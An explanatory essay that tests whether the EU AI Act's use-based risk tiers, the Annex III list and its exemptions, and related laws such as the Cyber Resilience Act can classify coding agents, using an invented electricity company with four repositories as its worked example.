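# Can use-based risk tiers classify coding agents?

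## Coding agents and the ways of sorting AI by risk

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that plans and carries out software work. It reads files, writes code and runs commands, with limited human involvement in each step. On GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, coding agents drafted 110 million proposed changes in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March.

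Many AI laws, including the European Union's AI Act, base the duties attached to a system on its intended purpose. These duties are heavy for a system that ranks job applicants and almost nonexistent for a spam filter. A coding agent has one stated purpose, writing software, but that software can be a web page, a hiring system or the controls of a power grid. It is unclear which risk tier the agent belongs in, or whether any single tier can fit it.

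### From an instruction to live software

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, in one line, to fix a bug that stops people with an apostrophe in their surname from logging in to a website. The agent consists of a large language model, which produces text, and an ordinary program around it, often called a harness, which gives the model tools to open files, change them and run commands. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, defines a coding agent as a language model running in a loop with access to tools and a goal to complete.

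*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs in OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the model the engineer's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model replies with either a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder, or a final message, which ends the loop. The harness carries out each tool request, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. A single task can take hundreds of rounds.

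In the early rounds of work on the login bug, the agent mostly reads. It searches the repository, which holds the program's code and the history of its changes, and opens the files that deal with logging in. Then it edits them. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes an agent that a technology company built for its own staff. Its editing tool replaces one targeted piece of text at a time, because models asked to rewrite a large file tend to cut it short. After editing, an agent usually runs the project's tests, reads the errors and edits again.

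How freely a coding agent can run commands depends on the product and its settings. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the same terminal, according to the manual page *How Claude Code works* by Anthropic. Its permission mode limits this by setting which actions need approval, and from whom or what. In the approval mode of Zup's agent, a person confirms each edit and command, but not file reads. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier instead screens most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

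When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to the repository that someone normally reviews before merging it. Stripe's *Minions*, the payments company's account of its in-house agents, shows how little human involvement there may be before this point. An engineer starts the agent with a chat message. The agent then works alone on an isolated machine, gets at most two rounds of the full automated tests, and prepares a pull request for people to review. But people don't always do the review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey in which 47% of 377 respondents in the US and Europe said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

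Merging makes a change part of the main code. A deployment pipeline, a set of automated steps, then tests the merged code and puts it into live use, often without anyone pressing a button. In *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026), an engineer reports merging 170 pull requests in seven days. About 150 of them went automatically to production, the machines that serve real users. Some of that code was live but switched off. Engineers often deploy a feature this way and turn it on later, so a mistake can be on a live system for a while before it has any effect.

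### What the agent does, and what its code does later

The login fix can go wrong at two times. While the agent is running, it might run a command that deletes a folder, overwrites a customer database or sends a password file to the wrong server. The damage is immediate, whether or not anyone merges the change. Some of it is easy to reverse. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. According to Anthropic's manual, it cannot do this for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

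The other kind of effect comes from the code after the agent has stopped. If the apostrophe fix also lets a malformed password through, the weakness stays in the login page until someone finds it, perhaps months later and on machines the agent never accessed. Either kind can produce a downstream effect, which is a consequence of the agent's code or commands in a system other than the agent.

Code written by agents can still need fixing after it passes review and tests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects with 5,044 human ones from the same repositories and period. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the human ones. In about 70% of cases, the same agent made the fix. The count of fixes doesn't measure how serious the faults were, and agents and people may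 have been given different sorts of work.

A safeguard against one kind of effect may do nothing about the other. Stripe's isolated machines have no connection to production, which keeps a bad command from reaching live payments. But a bad line of code that passes review becomes part of software that handles over $1 trillion in payments a year.

### Three ways to classify

Use-based classification sets a system's risk tier by what the system is meant to do. The key term in EU law is "intended purpose", which means the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. The technology hardly affects the tier. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent screening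 CVs is high-risk, while one summarising meeting notes has only transparency duties, even if both are built the same way. This approach works well when a product does one job, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the context of use is hard to determine in advance for a general-purpose agent.

Capability-based classification sets duties by what the underlying model can do, or by a stand-in such as training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. The reasoning is that a model able to find and exploit security holes is dangerous in many settings, whatever its stated purpose. This approach is practical because one assessment covers every product built on the model. But the classification is also the same for every customer, whether a company lets the same agent edit its holiday calendar or its payment system.

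Access-based classification sets a tier by what a particular installation of an agent can read, change, run or trigger with the access it has been given, and by what it can do without approval. Two installations of one product can therefore land in different tiers, and the tier can change when an administrator changes a setting. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, partly follows this approach. It sorts agents into seven types and adds extra structure only for coding assistants, citing their place in the software supply chain, their executable output and their ability to access systems directly. Access-based classification is laborious because someone has to find out what each installation can reach and do, and keep that information up to date.

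### The EU AI Act's tiers and dates

The AI Act uses the first two of these methods. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing. Agents are not a separate category, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the rules for systems and the rules for models both apply to them.

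The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers. The top tier bans certain practices, such as social scoring. The second, high-risk tier carries the main duties on testing, records and human oversight. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party safety assessment under existing EU law, as many medical devices do. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, access to essential services and critical infrastructure. The third tier carries transparency duties. Chatbots, for example, must let people know that they are dealing with AI. Everything else falls into the last tier, where the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

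Most coding agents run on a general-purpose AI model, which is one that can do a wide range of tasks. Nannini and colleagues note that if a software company builds an agent on another company's model, the law regulates the agent and the model separately, and the two companies have different obligations. All providers of general-purpose models must supply technical documentation and a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report incidents and protect them against attack. The threshold for that group is 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in training. The Commission can also designate other models, and a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it does so.

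The high-risk rules are not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed them. One reason was that the technical standards for companies to follow were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the amended dates.

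| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025; a ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child abuse material followed on 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk: uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

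### An invented electricity company

The methods are easier to compare on one set of facts, so take an invented example. A European electricity company buys a coding agent from a software vendor. The vendor is the agent's provider and the company its deployer. The agent opens 300 pull requests per working day, spread over four repositories:

- Repository A is the company's public website.
- Repository B is an AI system that ranks job applicants.
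- Repository C is ordinary, non-AI software that controls the breakers in substations, the switches that cut off part of the grid.
- Repository D is a shared library for login and logging, which A, B and C all use.

The number is realistic, because Stripe reports in the second part of its account that it merges over 1,300 pull requests a week written entirely by its agents, or about 260 per working day.

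A mistake in A might show customers the wrong tariff. In B it might push qualified applicants to the bottom of the list, and in C it might black out a district or leave a breaker closed when a fault should have opened it. The apostrophe fix would belong in D, which looks the most routine of the four. An error there could still lock engineers out of the breaker controls, or let strangers in, once C adopts the new version of the library. The agent, the model and the vendor's instructions are the same in every case.

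### What a good classification must do

A classification of coding agents has to give the same answer when different people apply it, and it has to separate dangerous installations from harmless ones. People also have to be able to apply it before harm occurs, and it has to lead to oversight that reduces the risk.

Agreement on an agent's risk tier matters because legal duties depend on the tier. If the vendor's lawyers put the agent in the lowest tier and an inspector later puts it in the high-risk one, the electricity company could not have known what to prepare for. But agreement alone is easy to get. A rule that every coding agent is high-risk would produce no disputes, but it would treat an agent used on a student's hobby page the same as one used on a substation.

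The classification therefore also has to distinguish between installations that carry different risks. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that definition unchanged. An installation that can only propose changes to the website differs in both probability and severity of harm from one that can merge code into the breaker software without approval, so a method that cannot distinguish them is of little use to the company.

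*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the EU's tiers rest on an abstract assessment that the legislator and the Commission made in advance. Waiting for accidents would be the surest way to learn which installations are dangerous, but the advance assessment lets the company look up its tier on the day it installs the agent. However, nobody has examined this particular agent in these repositories, and the facts may also change later. If a fifth program starts using the login library next year, a change to D will affect more programs than it did when the company did its paperwork.

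Finally, the label has to lead someone to do something useful. The usual response is human review, which is already scarce. In the survey that Kerner covers, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. If a high-risk label required a person at the electricity company to approve all 300 pull requests a day, reviewers might well spend less time on the few that affect the breakers.

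## Applying the EU's use-based test to a coding agent

The electricity company needs to know whether its coding agent is high-risk before it connects the agent to the four repositories. The test is in Article 6 of the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces the article's original text. The company must determine, in four steps, whether the product is an AI system, whether it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, whether its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, and whether an exemption applies.

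The vendor, not the electricity company, has to go through these steps. Under paragraph 13 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider makes the assessment, and market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, supervise it.

These guidelines are the Commission's most detailed reading of Article 6, but they are not final. The Act required them by 2 February 2026. The Commission released the draft on 19 May, and businesses could comment until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* help page still refers readers to the draft. Even the final version will not be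 binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects inspectors to start from the Commission's reading, so a vendor who departs from it will need written reasons.

### Which of the company's systems are AI systems

Under Article 3 of the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect a physical or virtual environment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that AI agents meet every part of this definition. The autonomy requirement covers both an agent that asks before every action and one that never asks. The part about affecting an environment fits an agent especially well, since it can change files and databases as well as produce text.

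This step also excludes most of the company's own software from the AI Act. The European Commission points out that many programs, including some that make automated decisions, are not AI systems. The website in repository A, the breaker software in C and the login library in D all follow fixed rules that engineers wrote, so only the applicant-ranking system in B and the agent itself are AI systems. If the agent introduces a fault into B, the Act regulates the faulty software, but it does not if the fault is in C.

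### Regulated products and their safety components

Article 6(1) covers regulated products, such as medical devices, cableways and radio equipment, and their safety components. A coding agent for software teams is not a product of this kind, but it is less clear whether it could be a safety component of one.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed the definition of a safety component after the draft guidelines came out. A safety component is now a part of a product or AI system that either has a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. A part has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The legislators thought the old definition could apply the high-risk label too widely, so they excluded systems that serve only purposes such as user assistance, automation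 or convenience, where these are unrelated to safety.

That seems to exclude a coding agent, whose purpose is to automate programming. But another new paragraph, Article 6(1b), brings back any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, and an agent could do that by writing a faulty breaker routine. The paragraph would cover the agent if read alone, but probably doesn't when read with the definition, because the agent writes a component of the breaker system and then stops, without becoming a component itself. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, dates the new paragraphs of Article 6 to 2 August 2028, so a court may not settle the point for years.

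### The list of uses in Annex III

A system outside Article 6(1) can still be high-risk under Annex III. Its eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Software development is not one of them. Only certain uses within each area are high-risk, and the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive. One entry under employment covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, including the ranking system in repository B.

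Under paragraph 77 of the draft, a system can be classified as high-risk by this route only if its intended purpose includes a use on the list. Paragraph 78 adds that the system need not be in use yet, because the provider must assess it before it goes on the market. So the vendor classifies the agent once, without having seen repositories A to D, and the result applies to every buyer.

Under paragraph 70, human approval does not change a system's risk tier. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that human oversight is one of the duties that follow from the high-risk label, under Article 14. A provider should not be able to avoid the label by promising the oversight it requires. This makes sense for a system that ranks applicants, because a busy recruiter may accept its ranking without checking it. But the same rule makes a coding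 agent's permission mode irrelevant, so an agent that waits for an engineer to approve every command is in the same tier as one that merges its own code overnight, although the second is much more likely to put a mistake into live use.

### Why the breaker software does not make the agent high-risk

Repository C looks like the strongest candidate for the high-risk tier because Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. But the European Commission interprets this entry narrowly. Under paragraphs 180 and 181, the AI system itself must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The entry excludes systems that only support staff, provide information, organise work or improve efficiency.

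The draft gives six functions that count as protection:

- detecting a situation that could directly cause physical harm
- detecting that equipment needs maintenance to avoid such harm
- preventing physical harm
- limiting it
- reducing its consequences
- supervising another system that performs a safety function

An AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is therefore high-risk, while one that manages the centre's trouble tickets or predicts the load on its network is not.

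The coding agent does none of these things when it edits repository C. The breaker software does, because it cuts off a line when there is a fault, but it is not an AI system and so cannot be in Annex III. The entry therefore covers neither. The result would be different if the company connected the same agent to live sensor readings and instructed it to open a breaker when the readings looked wrong, because the agent itself would then be protecting the grid. Even then, under paragraph 186, it would matter whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

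These distinctions are sometimes hard to apply. Detecting worn parts is on the list of safety functions, but one of the draft's road-traffic examples places a predictive maintenance system outside the high-risk tier. The European Commission explains that the system is only one of several precautions and that traffic can run without it. A grid operator with several layers of protection could make the same argument about almost any one of them.

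Under paragraph 190, the entry also applies only if a member state has identified the operator as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. If two grid operators install the same AI safety component on the same type of breaker and only one has this status, only that operator has a high-risk system. The vendor may not know which operator that is, because the Commission accepts that a critical operator need not disclose its status to suppliers. To address this, the Commission says that vendors can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for all customers, or that operators can demand this in their contracts without giving the reason.

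Repository D fits the entry even less well. Its login code exists to keep intruders out, and paragraph 187 excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity. Paragraph 185 also excludes components whose only purpose is to prevent damage by third parties. A vulnerability in the library could let an intruder open the breakers, but under the draft the library's purpose would still count as cybersecurity, not physical safety.

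### The four exemptions

An inspector might nevertheless decide that the agent has a listed use, perhaps because it works on the applicant-ranking system in B. The vendor could then try Article 6(3), which the draft calls the filter. It exempts a system on the list if the system is intended for at least one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates
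- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files

One of these is enough, and paragraph 88 does not require the system's risk to be measured separately. But the European Commission wants the exemptions interpreted narrowly because they take systems out of rules that protect people's rights. Osborne Clarke warns that the filter could be narrower than many providers expect.

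None of the four exemptions fits a coding agent well. Reformatting a file in B might be a narrow procedural task, but changing how the ranker weighs years of experience is not. The exemption for improving completed work could cover an agent that tidies an engineer's finished code, but it stops applying when the agent returns a substantially different solution, which is often what the engineer wanted. The exemption for detecting patterns in past decisions has little to do with programming.

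The vendor's best argument is that writing code is preparatory, because the agent has finished before anyone assesses an applicant. However, the draft also requires that the output can have very little effect on the later assessment. Changing one character in the ranking code could reorder every applicant, so the agent may influence the result more than any individual recruiter does. Under paragraph 71, human review can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot get an exemption merely by adding a person to the process.

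A system that profiles people can never use the exemptions. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. The ranking system does this to applicants, so it is high-risk even if one of the four conditions applies. It is less clear whether the agent also profiles people. An agent usually handles code, but it may test a fix by running the ranker on real applicants' records. An automated system would then be processing personal data and producing evaluations of people. The vendor could argue that the aim was to test the software, not to evaluate anyone. The company could avoid the question by giving the agent invented records to test with.

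A vendor that relies on an exemption must document its reasons before the agent goes on the market and register the agent in an EU database. The authorities can later review the decision and fine a vendor that misclassified an agent to avoid the rules.

### When the agent and the ranking system count as one

Paragraph 75 of the draft prevents a company from avoiding the high-risk tier by dividing a task among several AI systems, for example by having one extract data from CVs, another score them and a third write the shortlist. If the systems' combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, the European Commission assesses them as a single system. It applies the same principle to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Under paragraph 90, no part of such a system can use an exemption, however narrow its task is.

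The Commission excludes parts that are genuinely separable, go into service independently and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The law firm Freshfields describes this as a limited carve-out. The coding agent meets some of these conditions, since the company bought it separately and the ranker would keep working without it. But the agent contributes to a high-risk purpose whenever it changes the ranking code.

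Whether the agent and the ranker count as separate systems may depend on how the company has set up the agent. If the agent opens a pull request in B and stops, and an engineer merges the change the next day, the two look separate. If the agent checks the ranker's results every night and adjusts the weights by itself, they look much more like linked systems with one purpose. This is one of the few points in the draft where the behaviour of a particular installation could affect its tier.

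Paragraph 90 is also loosely drafted. As worded, a system seems to lose its exemption just by being part of an agentic system, even if it influences no decision about anyone. The paragraph also refers to paragraph 72, which is about evaluating natural persons, when it presumably should refer to paragraph 75. If the final version keeps this wording, a vendor whose product combines a coding agent with a second agent for code review might not be able to claim an exemption for either.

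### Two readings of the agent's purpose

The steps so far depend on the agent's purpose, and the draft can be read in two ways on this point. On the narrow reading, the agent's purpose is to write software. This is not a listed use, so the agent is not high-risk, whatever software a customer asks it to write.

The broad reading comes from paragraph 12, which covers products with many possible purposes. It applies if the vendor's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. In that case, the European Commission treats the high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose and the whole system as high-risk, especially if those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

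Some of these uses are clearly feasible for a coding agent. An agent that can open files and write text can rank a folder of CVs without writing any software. Paragraph 12 closely fits a product whose vendor advertises help with any task on a computer. The fit is less certain if the vendor advertises help with code in any language and any industry, because such an agent has one function in every context, while paragraph 12 refers to a generality of both contexts and functions.

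The two readings have the following results for the electricity company, assuming that the vendor has excluded nothing.

| Repository | Status of the software itself | Agent on the narrow reading | Agent on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: public website | Not an AI system | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| B: applicant ranking | High-risk AI system | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| C: breaker control | Not an AI system | Not high-risk | High-risk |
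| D: login and logging library | Not an AI system | Not high-risk | High-risk |

Neither reading distinguishes between the repositories. Under the narrow reading, an agent that edits breaker software is in the same tier as one that edits a student's hobby page. Under the broad reading, both are high-risk. The tier applies to the product the vendor sells, so the contents of a customer's repository cannot change it. The test also does poorly on agreement, because the vendor's lawyers could cite paragraph 77 for one answer and an inspector could cite paragraph 12 for the other.

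The choice of reading could also affect who inspects the agent. Under the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has sole responsibility for systems whose provider also develops the underlying general-purpose model. This would normally include a coding agent sold by the developer of its model. But the EU made an exception for systems under the critical infrastructure entry. If an agent has every listed use under paragraph 12, critical infrastructure is one of them, and a national authority could argue that it is responsible for the agent.

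The broad reading would be expensive for the vendor, which would have to meet the high-risk duties for all its customers, even if most of them never used the agent for anything in Annex III. It would also affect many general-purpose assistants, because they fit the description in paragraph 12. A vendor's obvious response is to exclude the high-risk uses.

### Excluding high-risk uses by contract

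Suppose the vendor's terms of service forbid customers to use the agent for any purpose in Annex III. The European Commission does not consider this enough if the vendor's overall presentation, examples or product positioning promotes those uses. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the vendor's materials. One customer story about a recruitment firm that built its screening tool with the agent could undermine the exclusion.

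It is also unclear what the sentence forbids. It may mean only that the agent must not rank applicants itself. The electricity company can follow that rule and still let the agent edit B, because the agent would only be changing code. But then the exclusion does not reduce the risk of a faulty change to the ranking code.

The vendor could write a stricter exclusion that covers all work on software with a listed use. The company would break it with the agent's first pull request in B. Blocking the agent's access to B would not be enough, because B uses the login library in D. When B adopts a new version of the library, the agent's changes to D become part of the ranking system. Under a strict interpretation, the company would also have to keep the agent out of D and any other shared code that B uses. The company would then lose much of the agent's benefit, even for its website.

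The vendor would also find it hard to enforce the exclusion. Code that ranks applicants can look almost the same as code that ranks search results, especially if the data arrives as columns of numbers. A filter that looked for words such as "applicant" would miss some systems that rank applicants and block harmless work, such as building a page about job openings. The vendor has to choose the agent's tier, but it is the electricity company that knows what B is for.

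An exclusion can still benefit the vendor even if customers ignore it. The Act distinguishes misuse from the intended purpose, and Article 25 can make the electricity company the provider if it turns the agent into a high-risk system. A vendor that has clearly ruled out such a change does not have to give the new provider documentation or technical access. The agent might then keep editing B while the company responsible for it knows less about how the agent works and fails.

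### The disagreement over coding agents

Nannini and colleagues take the narrow reading, at least in their table of the laws that apply to each type of agent. The table lists recruitment agents as high-risk, and finance agents as high-risk if they assess creditworthiness. Customer-service agents have a similar condition for credit and insurance decisions. The row for coding agents has no high-risk entry, even a conditional one. It lists the transparency duties in Article 50 and, if the agent's code goes into products with digital elements, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of such products. It also lists a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, with a note that open-ended code execution is a risk.

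Their paper appeared in April 2026, a month before the draft guidelines, so the table could not take account of paragraph 12. The table also fits poorly with their own method. They argue that an agent's regulatory profile depends on its domain, its external actions and the people whose rights those actions affect. An agent in repository B works on recruitment software and can change which applicants a recruiter sees first, while an agent in repository A changes a website. By these criteria, the two should have different profiles, but the table puts both in the same row.

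In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt are less confident that the test gives a definite answer, because they regard the intended purpose of a general-purpose agent as unsettled. Both readings are plausible because the vendor has to state what the agent is for before customers have decided. Under paragraph 12, if the vendor leaves the purpose open, the authorities presume that it includes the most heavily regulated uses. This gives inspectors a rule to apply, but it doesn't show what the agent will do at the electricity company.

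People who favour technology-neutral rules see less need to treat coding agents separately. Nannini and colleagues point out that legislators deliberately defined AI systems by their function so that the law would not need updating with each new architecture. They argue that the existing framework in principle already addresses the risks that agents amplify, though they think the draft standards only partly address some of these risks. It would also be hard to define which products a separate rule for coding agents covers, since many general assistants write code and a vendor could avoid the rule by calling its product something else.

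Another argument for neutrality is that the duties should attach to the system that affects people. The ranker in B is high-risk and has to meet the Act's requirements whether a person or an agent wrote it. On this view, a coding agent is a programming tool like a text editor or a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), and the law does not give those tools their own tier based on what programmers make with them.

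This argument is fairly convincing for B and weak for C. If the agent introduces a fault into the ranker, the testing the Act requires may still catch it. The breaker software is not an AI system, so the Act does not require testing it, and protection has to come from other laws or the company's engineers. The comparison with a compiler is also limited, because a compiler translates the program a programmer wrote, while an agent given a one-line request chooses which files to change and how.

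### Whether the Commission could add coding agents to the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without proposing a new law, through a delegated act that the Parliament and the Council can block but do not have to pass. Article 7, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, sets two conditions. The AI systems must be intended for use in an area the Annex already covers, and they must pose at least as great a risk as the systems already listed.

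Coding agents as a group would fail the condition on areas. Software development is not one of the eight areas, and Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses but not areas. A new area would need an ordinary amendment by the Parliament and the Council. But the Commission could try a narrower entry, such as AI systems intended to write or change software that controls the electricity supply, because critical infrastructure is already an area. It could try a similar entry under employment for AI systems intended to write or change software that selects job applicants.

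The condition on risk requires more judgement. The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* include how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, what harm it has already caused and how easily its effects can be reversed. The Commission therefore considers human control when deciding whether to list a use, although a vendor does not consider it when comparing its product with the list. The evidence on coding agents is incomplete. Barnett's count of later fixes is relevant to the probability of harm but not to its severity. Reversibility is also hard to assess, because restoring an earlier version of the breaker code is quick but does not undo a blackout.

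The European Commission must review the listed uses every year, so the question can come up regularly. Discussion of agents is at an early stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November 2026 and considered AI agents as one possible subject for future work.

A new entry would still depend on intended purpose. A vendor that sells a general coding agent could say it never intended the agent for electricity software, and an inspector could cite paragraph 12 in reply. The entry would apply most clearly to a vendor that markets its agent specifically to grid operators. That vendor may well have tested its agent on breaker software, yet a general-purpose competitor that had not would have a better chance of staying out of the high-risk tier.

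## Following the agent's code into the systems it affects

A defender of use-based tiers can accept that Article 6 gives a coding agent no sensible tier but argue that the agent doesn't need one, because EU law already classifies the software it builds. On this view, a separate tier for the agent would regulate the same fault twice.

This defence works only if, for each change the agent makes, some law covers the changed software, an identifiable company is accountable for it, and somebody checks it before it goes live.

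### A product that one company sells to another

Suppose a manufacturer sells substation controllers and uses a coding agent to write the controllers' software. The main law here is the Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 to regulate the cybersecurity of "products with digital elements". These are hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. The definition also includes components sold separately, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* notes, so a software library sold by itself can be a product.

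*EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes how the European Commission interprets these duties. The manufacturer must assess the product's security risks before selling it, and can't decide how much risk is acceptable based on its own risk appetite or on cost. If the available protections are not enough, it may have to change the product's design or intended purpose. It must then handle vulnerabilities and test the product regularly for a support period, normally at least five years. Repeating the same tests is not enough, because new threats may require new ones.

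Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

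None of this depends on who wrote the code. If the agent leaves a way around the controller's password check, the manufacturer is as responsible as if an employee had made the mistake. The defence works well here, and a tier for the agent would add little.

The electricity company is in a different position. If it developed A to D for its own use and sells none of them, the law applies to a change in each repository as follows.

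| Repository | Main law | Who is responsible | Required check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: public website | Data protection and consumer law | The company, as operator of the website | No specific check of each change |
| B: applicant ranking | AI Act, high-risk rules from 2 December 2027; data protection law | The company, as provider and deployer | Whether B still meets the high-risk requirements |
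| C: breaker control | Cybersecurity and grid rules; product liability law if someone is hurt | The company, as grid operator | Mostly up to the company, subject to national grid rules |
| D: login and logging library | The laws that apply to A, B and C | The company, in all of these roles | Only B's check, when B adopts the new version |

### A change to the website

The Cyber Resilience Act does not normally cover a website. Orrick explains that for the Act to apply, users have to receive the software and run it on their own systems, for example by downloading it. The company's customers only visit A, which runs on the company's servers.

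This could change without anyone editing A. If the company publishes a phone app that shows customers their meter readings, the app may be a product under the Act. If it is, server software that the company designed and that the app needs for one of its functions counts as "remote data processing" and is part of the product. If A supplies the meter readings, the agent's changes to the part of A that supplies them would then affect a regulated product.

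Without such an app, the company has to protect the personal data that customers enter and may be held responsible for showing them a misleading tariff, but nobody has to assess each change before release. That is probably acceptable for A, where the company can correct a wrong tariff and refund the difference.

### Who is responsible for the ranking system

Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service is its provider, even if the system is only for the company's own use. The electricity company is therefore both the provider and the deployer of B, even if the vendor's agent wrote most of the code.

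As provider, the company must manage B's risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. The company must also carry out a conformity assessment to show that B meets the high-risk requirements. Providers of recruitment systems do this assessment themselves, without an outside body, so the defence relies on a release check in which the company assesses its own work.

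B may also escape these duties for some time because it is already in use. The European Commission explains in paragraph 449 of its draft guidelines that the Act covers a high-risk system that predates a cut-off date only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the agent rewrites the ranking method in 2028, that could bring B under the high-risk rules for the first time.

The company would start with fewer duties if it had bought B from a recruitment software firm. That firm would be the provider and the company only the deployer. But Article 25, which the European Commission's *Article 25* page reproduces with the July 2026 amendments, would make the company the provider if it did any of the following:

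- put its own name or trademark on B, for example to offer it to a subsidiary as its own system
- made a substantial modification to B, which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects B's compliance or its intended purpose
- changed the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it became high-risk, for example by turning a general chat assistant into a tool for ranking CVs

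A coding agent makes it easy to do the second of these by accident. A recruiter might ask for B to score current employees for promotion as well, and the agent could add their performance reviews to the data in an afternoon. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a retailer that adapts a purchased system in this way and also adds video analysis, which Schnurr considers likely to be a substantial modification. Schnurr is less certain about a company that only adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page, although this can also change who gets an interview.

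Once the company becomes the provider, the recruitment software firm stops being the provider of that system. The firm still has to help the company, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Under the amended article, that help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. However, Schnurr finds no direct duty on the company to tell the firm about the modification, so the firm may not know that its help is needed.

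### What the agent's vendor owes the company

The vendor of the coding agent may have its own duties under Article 25(4). *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that the Act's cooperation rules also cover suppliers of tools, services and components. These suppliers must agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

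It is unclear whether a coding agent is such a tool. The duty covers tools that are "used or integrated in" a high-risk system. The agent is not integrated in B, which would run without it, and it is odd to say that a tool used to write B is used in B. But the same paragraph lets the AI Office draft model contracts for tools "used for or integrated into" high-risk systems, and this wording fits a coding agent much better.

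The answer matters for a vendor that forbids high-risk uses in its terms. Schnurr notes that such a restriction can remove the duty to help a new provider, but that the Act has no matching exception for suppliers under Article 25(4). A vendor could therefore forbid work on recruitment software and still owe the company information about the agent. Useful information would include how often the agent changes code outside the files it was asked to edit.

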